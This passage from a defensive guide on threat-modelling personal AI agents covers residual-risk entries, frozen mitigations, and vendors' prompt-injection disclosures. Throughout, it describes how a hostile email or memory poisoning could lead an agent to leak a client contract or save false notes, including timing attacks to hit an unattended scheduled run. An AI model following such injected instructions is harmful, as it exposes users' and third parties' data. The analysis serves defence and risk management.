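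| Path that stays open | The model can still follow a hostile email and open the contract. The text could then leave through a flaw in the provider's isolation, or through a link in the briefing if she clicks it |
| Conditions | The mail token is read-only; the run has no web, writing or command tools; the briefing is plain text |
| Worst outcome | A competitor reads a client's prices, and nobody can undo it |
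| Evidence | Test: with the sending tool restored for one run, the mail provider still refused to send. Configuration check: the job's tool list. Assumption: the provider keeps its customers' data apart |
| Checked | By her on 5 October 2026; next on 3 January 2027, or sooner if the model, tools or settings change |

She restored the sending tool for the test because without it the test could not have revealed a faulty token. She can also tell from the conditions when to stop relying on the score. For example, it would return to 9 if an extension let the morning run request web pages.

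## How should an entry record a mitigation that is partly built or frozen?

Every control in the project manager's entry for the morning run is working, but unfinished mitigations are harder to record. Suppose a colleague in IT built her planned recipient allowlist as a plugin for her agent. When she instructs the agent in conversation, the plugin blocks any message to an address outside the company, and she sends client mail herself from the agent's drafts. Scheduled runs take a different path through the software, so the plugin doesn't check their messages. Her colleague started to fix this but moved to another project, and nobody has set a date for resuming the work.

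The allowlist is a frozen mitigation, meaning someone designed or partly built it before work stopped with no date for resuming. If she records it as "in progress", readers will assume someone is finishing it, and if she records it as "done", they will assume it covers the 07:00 run.

### Seven states that "partial" can hide

People describe unfinished mitigations as "planned", "partial" or "in progress", and each of these words could refer to several of the states below.

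| State | What exists today | What protects the user now | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A recommendation or a ticket | Nothing | OpenClaw's recommendation to run skills in a sandbox |
| In progress | Unfinished code, with someone working on it | Nothing, until part of it is in use | The allowlist while her colleague was writing it |
| Built but switched off | Finished code that somebody has to enable | Nothing, until somebody enables it | AegisAgent's approval by two people, which Kumar lists as opt-in |
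| Working for some channels or modes | Finished code that covers some routes | Protection on those routes only | The allowlist in conversation |
| Frozen | A design or unfinished code, with nobody working on it | Only the parts that already work | The allowlist in scheduled runs |
| Withdrawn | A note of why the team gave it up | Nothing | A mail filter she removed because it blocked new clients |
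| Replaced by an accepted risk | A named person's decision, with a reason and an expiry date | Only the other controls | Apache Magpie's decision not to pin certificates |

The allowlist is in two of these states, depending on the mode, so a single status will be wrong for one mode. The project manager needs a status for each.

A control that is built but switched off is easy to mistake for a working one, because product documents list it among the features. OpenClaw rates the scanning of marketplace skills by VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, as "High when enabled", but the scan runs only if the marketplace's operator has supplied an access key for the service. The rating may be accurate when the scan runs, but a user who can't find out whether the key is in place shouldn't count the scan as protection.

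### Do existing tools have a status for frozen work?

OWASP's Threat Dragon, a free program for drawing diagrams and listing threats, lets users mark each threat as open, mitigated or not applicable. OWASP's *Threat generation* tells users to enter details such as the remediation applied, but the only fields the program always requires are the title and threat type. A modeller can therefore mark a threat as mitigated without explaining how.

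Threagile's *Agile Threat Modeling Toolkit* describes an open-source program that checks a written model of a system against a set of risk rules. The program's code documentation on pkg.go.dev lists six statuses: unchecked, in discussion, accepted, in progress, mitigated and false positive. Dependency-Track, which monitors flaws in the components that software projects use, has five: exploitable, in triage, false positive, not affected and not set. These five describe whether a flaw matters, but none shows whether anyone is fixing it. Dependency-Track does record who changed each status and when, so a reader can see how long a finding has gone without a decision.

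None of these programs has a status for frozen work. Other organisations' procedures offer a few alternatives:

- The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *How to audit unmitigated threats* covers threats that are valid but unmitigated. In Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, staff can choose "Needs Investigation" and explain the true position in a text field.
- University of Wisconsin–Madison's *OneTrust*, a guide to the university's risk software, defines "In Progress" as a risk that its owner is actively working on. The owner can also request an exception.
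- Musha's *Vulnerability states*, a page about a vulnerability tracker, has a backlog status for flaws that somebody has acknowledged and will fix eventually.
- Trend Micro's *Accept reported risk events* (2024) has an "Accepted" status for a risk that the user acknowledges but can't fix or mitigate at the moment.

| Nearest status | Tool | What a reader would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Threat Dragon | That part of the mitigation already works |
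| In progress | Threagile, OneTrust | That nobody is working on it |
| Exploitable | Dependency-Track | That a fix exists in unfinished form |
| Needs Investigation | Microsoft's tool | That the team already knows the threat is real |
| In backlog | Musha | That work had started, and that nobody may ever finish it |
| Accepted | Trend Micro's product | That unfinished code exists and somebody may return to it |

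The closest matches are Musha's backlog for the work and Trend Micro's "Accepted" for the risk. Using "Accepted" would be wrong unless someone has decided to accept the risk.

In most tools, the project manager should leave the threat open and begin its description with "Frozen since 14 September 2026", then state which part of the mitigation works.

"Mitigated" is the riskiest label for unfinished work because it can hide the threat. OWASP's *Getting started* explains that Threat Dragon's reports can leave out mitigated threats. DefectDojo's *OWASP Threat Dragon* says that when a team imports its model into DefectDojo, which collects security findings from many tools, open threats become active findings and mitigated threats become inactive ones. The label's meaning also varies between products. In Arctic Wolf's *Risk states*, "Mitigated" means that a compensating control has reduced a vulnerability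 that may still be there.

Counts of closed findings have a similar problem. According to DefectDojo's *Finding Status Definitions*, "Closed" in the program's older interface can include accepted risks and findings still under review. A manager who saw only the total could mistake an accepted risk for a fixed one.

Some software makes it hard to rate a risk whose mitigation is frozen. According to Scrut's *Risk Treatment*, a user who chooses to mitigate a risk must close every mitigation task before entering the residual risk. If a task were frozen, the project manager could not enter a residual rating unless she closed the task falsely or changed her choice to "Accept". The University of Wisconsin–Madison handles this better by using separate fields for the target risk level and the progress of the treatment, so a team can record "Low" as its goal without treating it as the current rating.

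### Three published examples

OpenClaw's recommendation R-008 concerns T-ACCESS-002, a threat that depends on how well the software can verify an identifier such as a sender's account name. R-008 begins "Implemented in core". The central software can now grade the strength of that verification, and its security audit can report problems. The remaining work includes adopting the feature in each chat channel and verifying that adoption.

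A reader could take "Implemented" to mean the work is finished, but a channel that hasn't adopted the feature gains nothing from it. The maintainers kept R-008 among their open recommendations, and OpenClaw still rates the threat as a medium risk. But the summary doesn't list the channels that have adopted the feature or give an owner or a date, so a reader can't tell whether the remaining work is in progress or frozen. The project manager uses one channel to command her agent, so the list of channels would matter more to her than the overall progress.

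Kumar rates AegisAgent's threat T-B6, memory poisoning, as a high residual risk because the control is "not yet built". The planned control would label memory writes from untrusted sources and require approval for them, but it does not lower the rating until AegisAgent can enforce it. Approval by two people is optional, so the risk that an agent's owner approves their own dangerous action likewise stays at medium. The entry for T-B6 includes a ticket number but no date, so readers cannot tell whether anyone is working on the control.

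Holliday & Associates' *STRIDE Threat Assessment* (2026) covers a home deployment of OpenClaw with six agents. The consultancy worked from public documentation in March 2026 without testing anything, and it warns that the real settings may differ. It found 46 threats and classed the mitigation as implemented for 4, partial for 35 and absent for 7. All 11 critical threats were classed as partial.

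That group contains very different situations:

| Threat | Why the mitigation is partial | What would complete it |
|---|---|---|
| An email or invitation contains hidden instructions | The defence depends on how the model responds | Nothing known; limits on tools can reduce the harm |
| A permitted command receives harmful arguments | The allowlist checks the command but not its arguments | More code |
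| The agent changes its own configuration | It can do so unless the owner has denied it the editing tools | A check of the installation |
| The agent handles a hostile webhook as instructions | One setting removes the wrapper around outside content | Leaving that setting off |
| The main agent can read the whole disk | The restriction to its own workspace is off | Changing one setting |

The total of 35 doesn't distinguish the last threat, which an owner could deal with in minutes, from the first, which nobody knows how to defend against fully. Holliday & Associates also conclude that the residual risk is probably acceptable for an owner with enough expertise, but they don't give a residual rating for any threat. All the critical threats are in the "partial" group, so a reader can't check that conclusion.

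The three documents would classify the same work differently. Kumar's unbuilt memory control would count as no mitigation in the consultancy's table, and R-008 would probably count as partial. An owner who compared only the labels would learn little about which agent was safer.

### No half credit for an open path

Residual risk reflects only the mitigations that are working now, so Kumar was right to give the planned memory control no credit. For the same reason, a mitigation with partial coverage gets no partial credit if an attacker can choose the path it leaves uncovered.

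Suppose 90% of the messages from the project manager's agent go out during conversations, where the allowlist works. That figure doesn't by itself justify reducing the estimated risk of a leak by 90%, or even by half. Let *c* be the share of paths that the mitigation covers and *u* the chance that an attack on an uncovered path succeeds. Assume that attacks on covered paths always fail.

- If chance decides which path an attack takes, it succeeds with probability (1 − *c*) × *u*.
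- If the attacker decides, it succeeds with probability *u*, however large *c* is, until the mitigation covers every path.

With *c* at 90% and *u* at 10%, the first probability is 1% and the second is 10%. The allowlist makes no difference to an attacker who can choose, and a stranger can do so quite easily here by sending the email in the evening, so that the 07:00 run reads it first.

One of several objections to this rule is that the attacker may not know where the gap is. That would mostly just delay the attack, because sending another email takes almost no effort. If each email had an independent 10% chance of reaching an uncovered path, the attacker would have a better than even chance of reaching one within seven attempts.

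The open path may also be harder to use than the closed ones. If the only open path began with a document that a colleague had shared, a stranger would first have to take over the colleague's account. A lower rating is then reasonable because the remaining path is difficult, and MATRA's weakest-path scoring would produce one. Closing most of the paths would not by itself justify a lower rating.

OWASP's AIVSS instead gives an incomplete mitigation a fixed discount. This makes some sense for a mitigation that covers every path imperfectly, such as a detector that misses a few attacks on each, because an attacker can't be sure which attempts will get through. It makes much less sense for a mitigation with a gap in its coverage, such as an allowlist that one kind of run skips entirely.

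The most practical objection is that the rule could discourage people. A team might protect nine channels out of ten and see no change in the overall rating. Separate ratings for each channel partly solve this, because nine of them would improve. The team could also improve the overall rating by disconnecting the tenth channel, which is quicker than finishing the code. The project manager did something similar when she removed the sending tool from the 07:00 run.

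### When chance decides the path

An entry can count partial coverage against accidents, because nobody chooses where a mistake will happen. Suppose the agent sends 2,000 messages a year and addresses one in 1,000 to the wrong person outside the company. Without an allowlist, the project manager should expect two such mistakes a year. If the allowlist covers the 1,800 messages sent in conversation, she should expect 0.2 a year, from the other 200.

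This calculation assumes that mistakes are equally common in both kinds of run. If the agent made all of them in scheduled runs, an allowlist that worked only in conversation would prevent none. Mistakes may also do more damage when nobody is present to notice them. Before she credits the allowlist with reducing the risk, she should check where past mistakes happened as well as how many messages each mode sends.

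She should therefore keep two entries for misdirected mail, one for mistakes and one for attacks, because the half-finished allowlist can lower the first rating without changing the second.

Similarly, if a provider releases a new protection gradually, starting with a random half of its customers, an attacker who emails all of them will reach about half as many unprotected agents. The provider can count that as progress. But each customer is either covered or not, so the project manager should count the protection fully or not at all.

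### How frozen code decays

The finished part of a frozen mitigation can weaken even if nobody changes it. *Lightweight Threat Model* (Aranguren and Aranguren, 2026) reviews Super Tanks, an open-source program that checks agents' actions before they take effect. All tool calls are supposed to pass through one gateway, but the paper warns that new tools or fallback routes could depart from this design if developers don't keep the tests and registration rules up to date. For example, a developer might copy a new tool into the wrong allowlist, or the software might let a tool through because the tool has no wrapper to enforce the check.

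Aranguren and Aranguren recommend that the gateway refuse any high-impact tool that has no wrapper. Their review took 1.35 working days and included no live attacks, so they identified ways the protection could decay but not how often this happens.

The project manager's allowlist could decay for several reasons:

- **The model changes.** A new model might put a contract's text into a calendar invitation where the old one would have written an email. Tests with the old model would not reveal this.
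- **The tools change.** If she installs an extension that can invite guests or post messages, its output won't pass through a plugin that checks only email.
- **Permissions change.** When she renews her mail login, the new token might allow the morning run to send mail again.
- **The platform changes.** OpenClaw turned its heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs. Code written for the old mechanism might never run under the new one.
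- **The list goes out of date.** If her company gives up an old domain that is still on the list, a stranger could register it and become a permitted recipient.

Routine maintenance can do similar damage. In the home deployment that Holliday & Associates assessed, two configuration files had to agree, and changing only one could weaken security without warning. One common way of editing the files also reset their permissions, so other users of the computer might be able to read them until someone corrected the permissions.

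Threagile can detect entries that no longer match any risk in the current model, and an option makes it log them and continue. This helps to clear out entries for threats that have disappeared. It doesn't show whether a mitigation still works, so the project manager also needs to repeat her tests.

The unfinished part needs even more caution because nobody has been running it, so an update could break it unnoticed. If her colleague returns in the spring, he should treat his old code as a proposal and test it against the current model, tools and permissions before anyone counts it as a mitigation.

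### The full entry

The project manager's entry is about a hostile email that makes her agent send a client's contract to a stranger. She rates the threat for each mode on the same scale as before, and the inherent risk is 9 in every mode.

| Mode | Does the allowlist work? | Other controls that work now | Likelihood | Impact | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | She approves each web request and each change to a shared folder; command tools are off | Moderate | High | 6 |
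| 07:00 run | No | Read-only mail token; no web, writing or command tools; plain-text briefing | Low | High | 3 |
| Any other scheduled job | No | None | High | High | 9 |

The 07:00 run has a lower residual risk than conversation, even though the allowlist works only in conversation. In conversation, the agent still has other tools that could send data out, and the project manager might approve a harmful web request by mistake. The 07:00 run has no such tools. Its low rating comes entirely from compensating controls that apply only to that job. A new scheduled job would start without the allowlist or those controls.

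If she had written "allowlist: partial, risk 6" for the whole agent, the rating would have been too high for the morning run and too low for a new job. The rest of the entry records why the ratings differ and when they stop being valid.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended mitigation | A plugin that refuses mail to any address outside the company's domain |
| Status | Working in conversation since 24 August 2026; frozen for scheduled runs since 14 September 2026 |
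| Coverage | Email sent in conversation, including CC and BCC; no scheduled runs, calendar invitations or web requests |
| Reason for the freeze | The colleague who wrote the plugin moved to another project, and the code that would call it from scheduled runs is unfinished |
| Compensating controls | The 07:00 run is read-only; she has deleted the 30-minute check; she will not create another scheduled job that can send mail or request web pages |
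| Target | A risk of 3 for a scheduled job that can email colleagues but has no web, writing or command tools |
| Evidence | On 5 October 2026 the plugin refused a test message to her private address in conversation; the same message went out from a temporary scheduled job, which she then deleted |
| Owner of the risk | The project manager |
| Owner of the unfinished work | The head of IT, who decides whether it resumes; nobody is assigned to it now |
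| Acceptance expires | 3 January 2027; the 07:00 job stops then unless she renews it |
| Reopen sooner if | The model, platform, tools or mail token change; somebody creates a scheduled job; the company's domains change; a test fails; an attack by this route becomes known; IT resumes or abandons the work |

The test from the temporary job confirms that the gap is real. Without it, she would be relying on her colleague's account of which runs the plugin covers. She used a harmless message and her own private address, so the failed check did no damage.

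Her promise not to create another job is the weakest compensating control, because no code enforces it. She could forget it, or an extension could add a job during installation. A monthly check of the list of scheduled jobs would catch either case, but the job might already have run by then.

The expiry date replaces a completion date. GitLab asks for a due date or milestone on every threat, but any due date for frozen work would be invented. Musha requires a reason and an expiry date before a user can accept a risk, and UK Government Security's *Responding to and mitigating security risks* advises teams to keep reviewing such decisions as threats and vulnerabilities change. A review on the expiry date catches gradual changes that nobody noticed, while the listed events prompt an earlier review when something obvious happens.

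On 3 January she can ask IT to resume the work, renew the acceptance if she has the authority, or record the scheduled part as withdrawn. Renewal should require a new test in each mode, because the software may have changed since the October test. If nobody has worked on the plugin after two renewals, "withdrawn" is probably the more accurate status. The read-only run would then become the permanent mitigation, and she would stop planning for a morning run that can send mail.

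## Who accepts the remaining risk?

The project manager's entry lists her as the owner of the risk that a hostile email causes a client's contract to leak. She may be the wrong person to accept it, since the contract isn't hers alone and she can't inspect most of the software that protects it. The makers of personal agents don't take on this risk, and some tell users this more clearly than others.

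### What OpenClaw excludes

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* excludes reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past another boundary. This rule is narrower than the one in February 2026, which excluded "Prompt injection attacks" altogether. For example, OpenClaw treated the faulty configuration guard in OSV's entry as a vulnerability because a manipulated model could use it to cross such a boundary.

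Elsewhere OpenClaw seems to take the opposite view. Its threat model rates direct prompt injection as a critical risk with the highest priority, and in May 2026 OpenClaw declared on its trust site that "Nothing is out of scope". These statements are compatible because each concerns the scope of something different:

| Scope of | What it decides | Does it include prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability reports | Which reports the maintainers act on | Only if the attack also gets past another boundary |
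| Threat model | Which dangers the analysts describe and rate | Yes, direct and indirect |
| Security programme | Which parts of OpenClaw the maintainers review | The statement is about components, such as the mobile apps and the skill marketplace, not kinds of attack |

OpenClaw's entry on direct injection lists the reporting exclusion as a current mitigation, although refusing reports doesn't make attacks less likely or less harmful. The word "critical" can also mislead, because the trust site sets a seven-day target for fixing critical vulnerabilities but no such target applies to critical threats.

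OpenClaw's policy treats memory files as trusted, on the reasoning that anyone who can edit them is already a trusted operator. But the agent edits them too, and the same policy says that the agent is "not a trusted principal". A stranger could therefore send an email that gets the agent to save a false note, without having direct access to the files. The maintainers would probably still close a report of this attack as prompt injection.

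### Is the exclusion reasonable?

Prompt injection is a known property of language models, and OpenClaw's users can choose among models from several companies. If someone reports that a model obeyed an email, no patch by the maintainers would fully fix the problem, and a reworded email could produce another report. David C likewise advises treating injection as a residual risk. OpenClaw's policy counts only broken boundaries, which directs the maintainers' time to defects that code can repair. Their time is limited because OpenClaw has no budget for paid reports and receives many theoretical findings from automated scanners. The policy also states the danger openly, telling readers to assume that injected content can manipulate the agent.

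A user who sees "out of scope" may conclude that the danger is small or that someone else is handling it. The exclusion can also keep users from hearing about leaks. Microsoft's EchoLeak flaw received a catalogue number and a severity score, but a leak through a tool that an OpenClaw user had permitted might never lead to a public advisory. A buyer who compared products by their number of advisories could then wrongly conclude that a product with fewer advisories is safer.

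The rule also works worst for the least protected users. OpenClaw leaves the sandbox and command approvals off by default, so an injected command has no boundary to bypass. The same attack might count as expected behaviour on a default installation but as a vulnerability on a carefully configured one.

OpenAI, by contrast, rewards researchers who find new prompt-injection paths, but it trains its own models and has money for bounties. For a project like OpenClaw, the exclusion is a reasonable way to sort reports, provided that users can easily see which risks it leaves to them. The maintainers could also collect examples of emails that defeat the wrapper, without promising to fix each one, so that users have some evidence of how well the wrapper works.

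### What other makers tell users

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* is written for users of Cowork, an agent that can read files, use a browser and work in connected applications. It says the impact of a failure depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and is allowed to do. Cowork runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic warns that this isolation doesn't limit what the agent reads or does through a connected mailbox. After listing its safeguards, Anthropic says the chances of an attack are "still non-zero".

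A user can choose to approve actions manually, have Claude screen them, or skip approvals. Even when Claude screens actions, it still doesn't screen a connector tool that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks that tool as destructive.

The 07:00 run follows only part of Anthropic's advice on scheduled tasks. Anthropic suggests starting with summaries, which is what the project manager wants, but advises against scheduling anything that accesses sensitive files or sends messages. Her read-only run sends nothing, but it does read client mail. Anthropic asks users to review the results of each run, since they can't monitor it live, and says they remain responsible for what scheduled tasks do. It has added to its list of user responsibilities as the product has grown. In February 2026, the list mentioned neither scheduled tasks nor computer use, in which Claude clicks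 and types on the user's screen.

Some of the assurances have changed too. In late October 2026 Anthropic told users that Claude always asks before permanently deleting files, "in any mode". A month later Anthropic wrote on the same page that this protection doesn't cover computer use. A user who had relied on the earlier wording would need to reconsider, whether the product had changed or only its description.

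OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls prompt injection "a frontier security challenge". OpenAI has also reported that an attack found by outside researchers in 2025 worked 50% of the time in testing, when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source about a new-employee process. This figure covers one attack with one request, so it isn't a general success rate, but it gives a user a better idea of what can happen than calling the risk "non-zero" does.

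That request was broad, and OpenAI advises against broad requests. IT Brew's *Enterprise pros examine how ChatGPT's agent mode prompts can go awry* (2025) lists measures from OpenAI's help pages, including switching off connectors that a task doesn't need and not giving the agent open-ended instructions to act on one's email. OpenAI's Atlas browser also has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. This removes much of the danger on ordinary websites, but the agent can't read a mailbox without access to the account. Willison worries that OpenAI's talk of layered defences will give users a false sense of security.

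Google's white paper is less specific about the user's part. It says agents need well-defined human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. The review on Shostack + Friends Blog calls for a clearer division of duties between Google and its customers, since most of the validation work the paper describes seems to fall to the customers.

| Maker | Remaining risk | Settings that reduce it | What the user has to do |
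|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Users should assume that someone can manipulate the model | Sender allowlists, tool policy, sandbox | Choose the settings and check that they are on |
| Anthropic, for Cowork | The chance of an attack is "non-zero" | Access to folders and connectors, manual approval | Watch for odd behaviour, review scheduled runs, answer for every action |
| OpenAI, for ChatGPT and Atlas | Injection is a "frontier security challenge"; one tested attack worked half the time | Connectors, logged-out mode, confirmations | Give narrow instructions and check consequential actions |
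| Google, in its white paper | Neither fixed restrictions nor the model's judgement is enough alone | Limits on the agent's powers | Control and validate the agent, with no clear division of duties |

The disclosures give users enough information to choose safer settings, but too little to estimate how likely an attack is. They also rely on users to supervise the agent, which users can't always do. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody should expect to validate every command, and asks users to look for unexpected patterns instead. A hijacked run that reads the usual mailbox and writes a normal-looking summary may show no such pattern.

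### Advice from public bodies

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises individuals and organisations to give agents read-only access where possible and to require explicit approval before an agent sends external email, deletes data or changes permissions. It also suggests checking content before the agent stores it in memory, setting expiry limits on those memories, and capping tool calls and spending in case the agent gets stuck in a loop.

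Most of this matches what the project manager has already done. The centre adds an incident plan that covers containing the agent, replacing its access tokens, reviewing what it could reach and telling the people affected. She should write down in advance how to revoke the mail token and whom to call, because her agent could come under attack while she is on holiday.

No organisation can fully follow the centre's recommendation to separate instructions from retrieved content and not to let documents become instructions. Even in a design such as CaMeL, the model that reads a document can still follow instructions in it.

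### Who can validly accept it?

Signing off on a risk means little unless the person signing understands what could happen and has authority over whatever might be lost. Consumers often lack that understanding, because they can't see how a provider separates its customers' data, and a "non-zero" chance could be 0.5% or 50%.

Users can still judge the worst outcome, which depends mostly on what they have connected. Someone who would never let a stranger read a folder shouldn't connect it just because an attack seems unlikely. Users can judge this only if the maker describes the product correctly. According to OpenClaw's trust site in May 2026, commands outside an allowlist needed approval by default. According to its current trust model, the default has no approval prompts. A user who relied on the first description would have accepted a smaller risk than the one they faced. Anthropic can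 tell users that they are responsible for the agent's actions, but that doesn't show that users understood the risk.

An employee may understand the risk but lack the authority to accept it. OpenAI says in its guide for companies that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. A provider that runs the platform handles tasks such as isolating customers from one another, while the company decides which data the agent may access and when it needs approval. An employee who connects a work mailbox without asking has made the decision about data access on the company's behalf.

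Institutions can also pass responsibility to their users. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* (2026) tells the university's users that they are responsible for anything Claude does for them, including messages sent and files changed. This is a useful warning against carelessness, but it doesn't give staff the right to risk other people's records, and the university still has to decide which records an agent may read.

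The project manager can accept the risk of a late or incomplete briefing if it affects only her. For the contract leak, she should ask whoever is responsible for client data at her company to accept or refuse the risk, and record that person's name in the entry. The company can also get answers more easily than she can, because it can ask a vendor for its threat model and past security audits before buying, as OpenAI recommends for third-party services.

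Neither the project manager nor her company can consent for the people who write to her. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) describes a similar problem with medical devices. A doctor chooses an implant, and an insurer may pay for it. If the implant constantly broadcasts personal information, the harm falls on the patient, who may never have dealt with the maker. A job applicant who emails a CV to the project manager is in much the same position, except that the applicant doesn't know there is an agent.

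A notice in her email signature would not warn new correspondents in time, because they would see it only after sending their first message. Asking every stranger for consent isn't practical either. She can reduce the harm by keeping job applications, medical details and similar mail out of the agent's reach. She should also rate the impact of a leak by how much it would harm the person affected. If the agent leaked a colleague's reason for sick leave, she might only have to apologise, while the colleague might suffer far more.

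### One owner's accepted trade-offs

*Threat Model Summary*, part of a published design for a personal assistant, shows how an individual can state such decisions openly. The design addresses six classes of threat, including stolen credentials and automation that keeps running after its owner has lost interest. It explicitly excludes four others: seizure of the hardware, compromise of outside providers, deliberate misuse by the owner, and attackers with the resources of a state.

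The design gives a reason for each threat it excludes. For example, it excludes a determined attack on a provider because a personal deployment can't defend against one. *Rationalizing threat models* recommends admitting this openly, since people are tempted to find some other justification for leaving out a threat they can't stop.

The owner also accepts some inconvenience in return for control. The assistant stops when supervision is unavailable, approvals slow it down, and it has abilities that the owner doesn't let it use. The owner can validly accept this because they bear most of the inconvenience and can change the settings at any time.

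The list is an incomplete record of residual risk. Its six classes don't include indirect prompt injection, although the restrictions would limit what an injected instruction could do. The accepted trade-offs have no expiry date. If a provider leaked the assistant's data, other people mentioned in it could also be harmed, so excluding provider leaks isn't entirely the owner's decision.

The assistant has its own accounts and never receives its owner's credentials. The project manager could do something similar by setting up a separate mailbox for her agent, with a rule that forwards only project mail to it. Her 07:00 briefing would miss some messages, but a hijacked run could no longer search years of correspondence.

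### Should makers publish their threat models?

Kohnfelder and Shostack urge makers to publish their threat models so that customers can compare the threats the designers considered with the ones they care about. A customer who found a gap could add a compensating control. They cite precedents such as the threat model for the data-transfer program cURL, and Apple and Google's published account of risks in their COVID exposure notifications. They say many critics of the notifications were objecting to designs they had only imagined, and that a public document addressed those concerns. Theirs is a position paper, and they leave measuring the benefits to later research.

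They also expect European law to help. From late 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many digital products to include a risk assessment in their technical documentation, which they call tantamount to requiring publication. That overstates the requirement, because a duty to document something isn't necessarily a duty to publish it. Another provision they quote is more promising for users because it requires a product to come with information about any known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks.

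Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the usual objection that publishing a threat model helps attackers. They argue that if a threat model would help an attacker, it has probably exposed a real vulnerability, which the maker should fix instead of hiding. They add that determined attackers don't need a published model, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's secretive Natanz nuclear facility showed. In *Publish your threat model!*, Shostack points out that makers now publish lists of their software's components without catastrophe. This comparison is weak because a list of components doesn't show which defences are missing.

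Unfinished mitigations are the hardest case. AegisAgent's entry on memory poisoning shows everyone that the planned control doesn't exist. In their checklist for publishers, Kohnfelder and Shostack warn that missing or ineffective mitigations are "invitations to attack". They advise fixing the problem first, but that doesn't help when work has stopped. They have met this conflict only in products that had to stay compatible with older versions, and even then they want customers to know about the weakness so that those customers can upgrade.

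The same reasoning supports publishing an entry about a frozen mitigation if users can act on it. AegisAgent's users can stop their agents from saving notes, and an attacker could probably discover the missing control by trying an attack. The maker can describe the gap and a workaround without printing a message that exploits it. OpenClaw's maintainers make a similar distinction on their trust site, where they promise an open threat model but say they will fix serious findings from their code review before disclosing them.

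In *Should We Publish Threat Models?*, Mavaddat argues that a threat model detailed enough to be useful is usually too sensitive to share, and that readers may mistake the designers' intentions for guarantees. The published models of OpenClaw, AegisAgent and Apache Magpie count against the first claim, because all three contain details that a user can act on. His second concern is well founded. Someone who trusted the sandbox in OpenClaw's diagram, for example, could end up more confident than someone who had read nothing. A maker that publishes a threat model therefore has to keep it up to date and say which controls are running.

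The case for publication applies to products with many users, but the project manager has little reason to publish her own page. The page gives the hour when her agent runs unattended, the domain on her allowlist and the kinds of job that the allowlist doesn't cover. Other users would learn little from these details, but someone planning an attack on her could use all of them. She should share the page with the head of IT and with whoever accepts the risk to client data.
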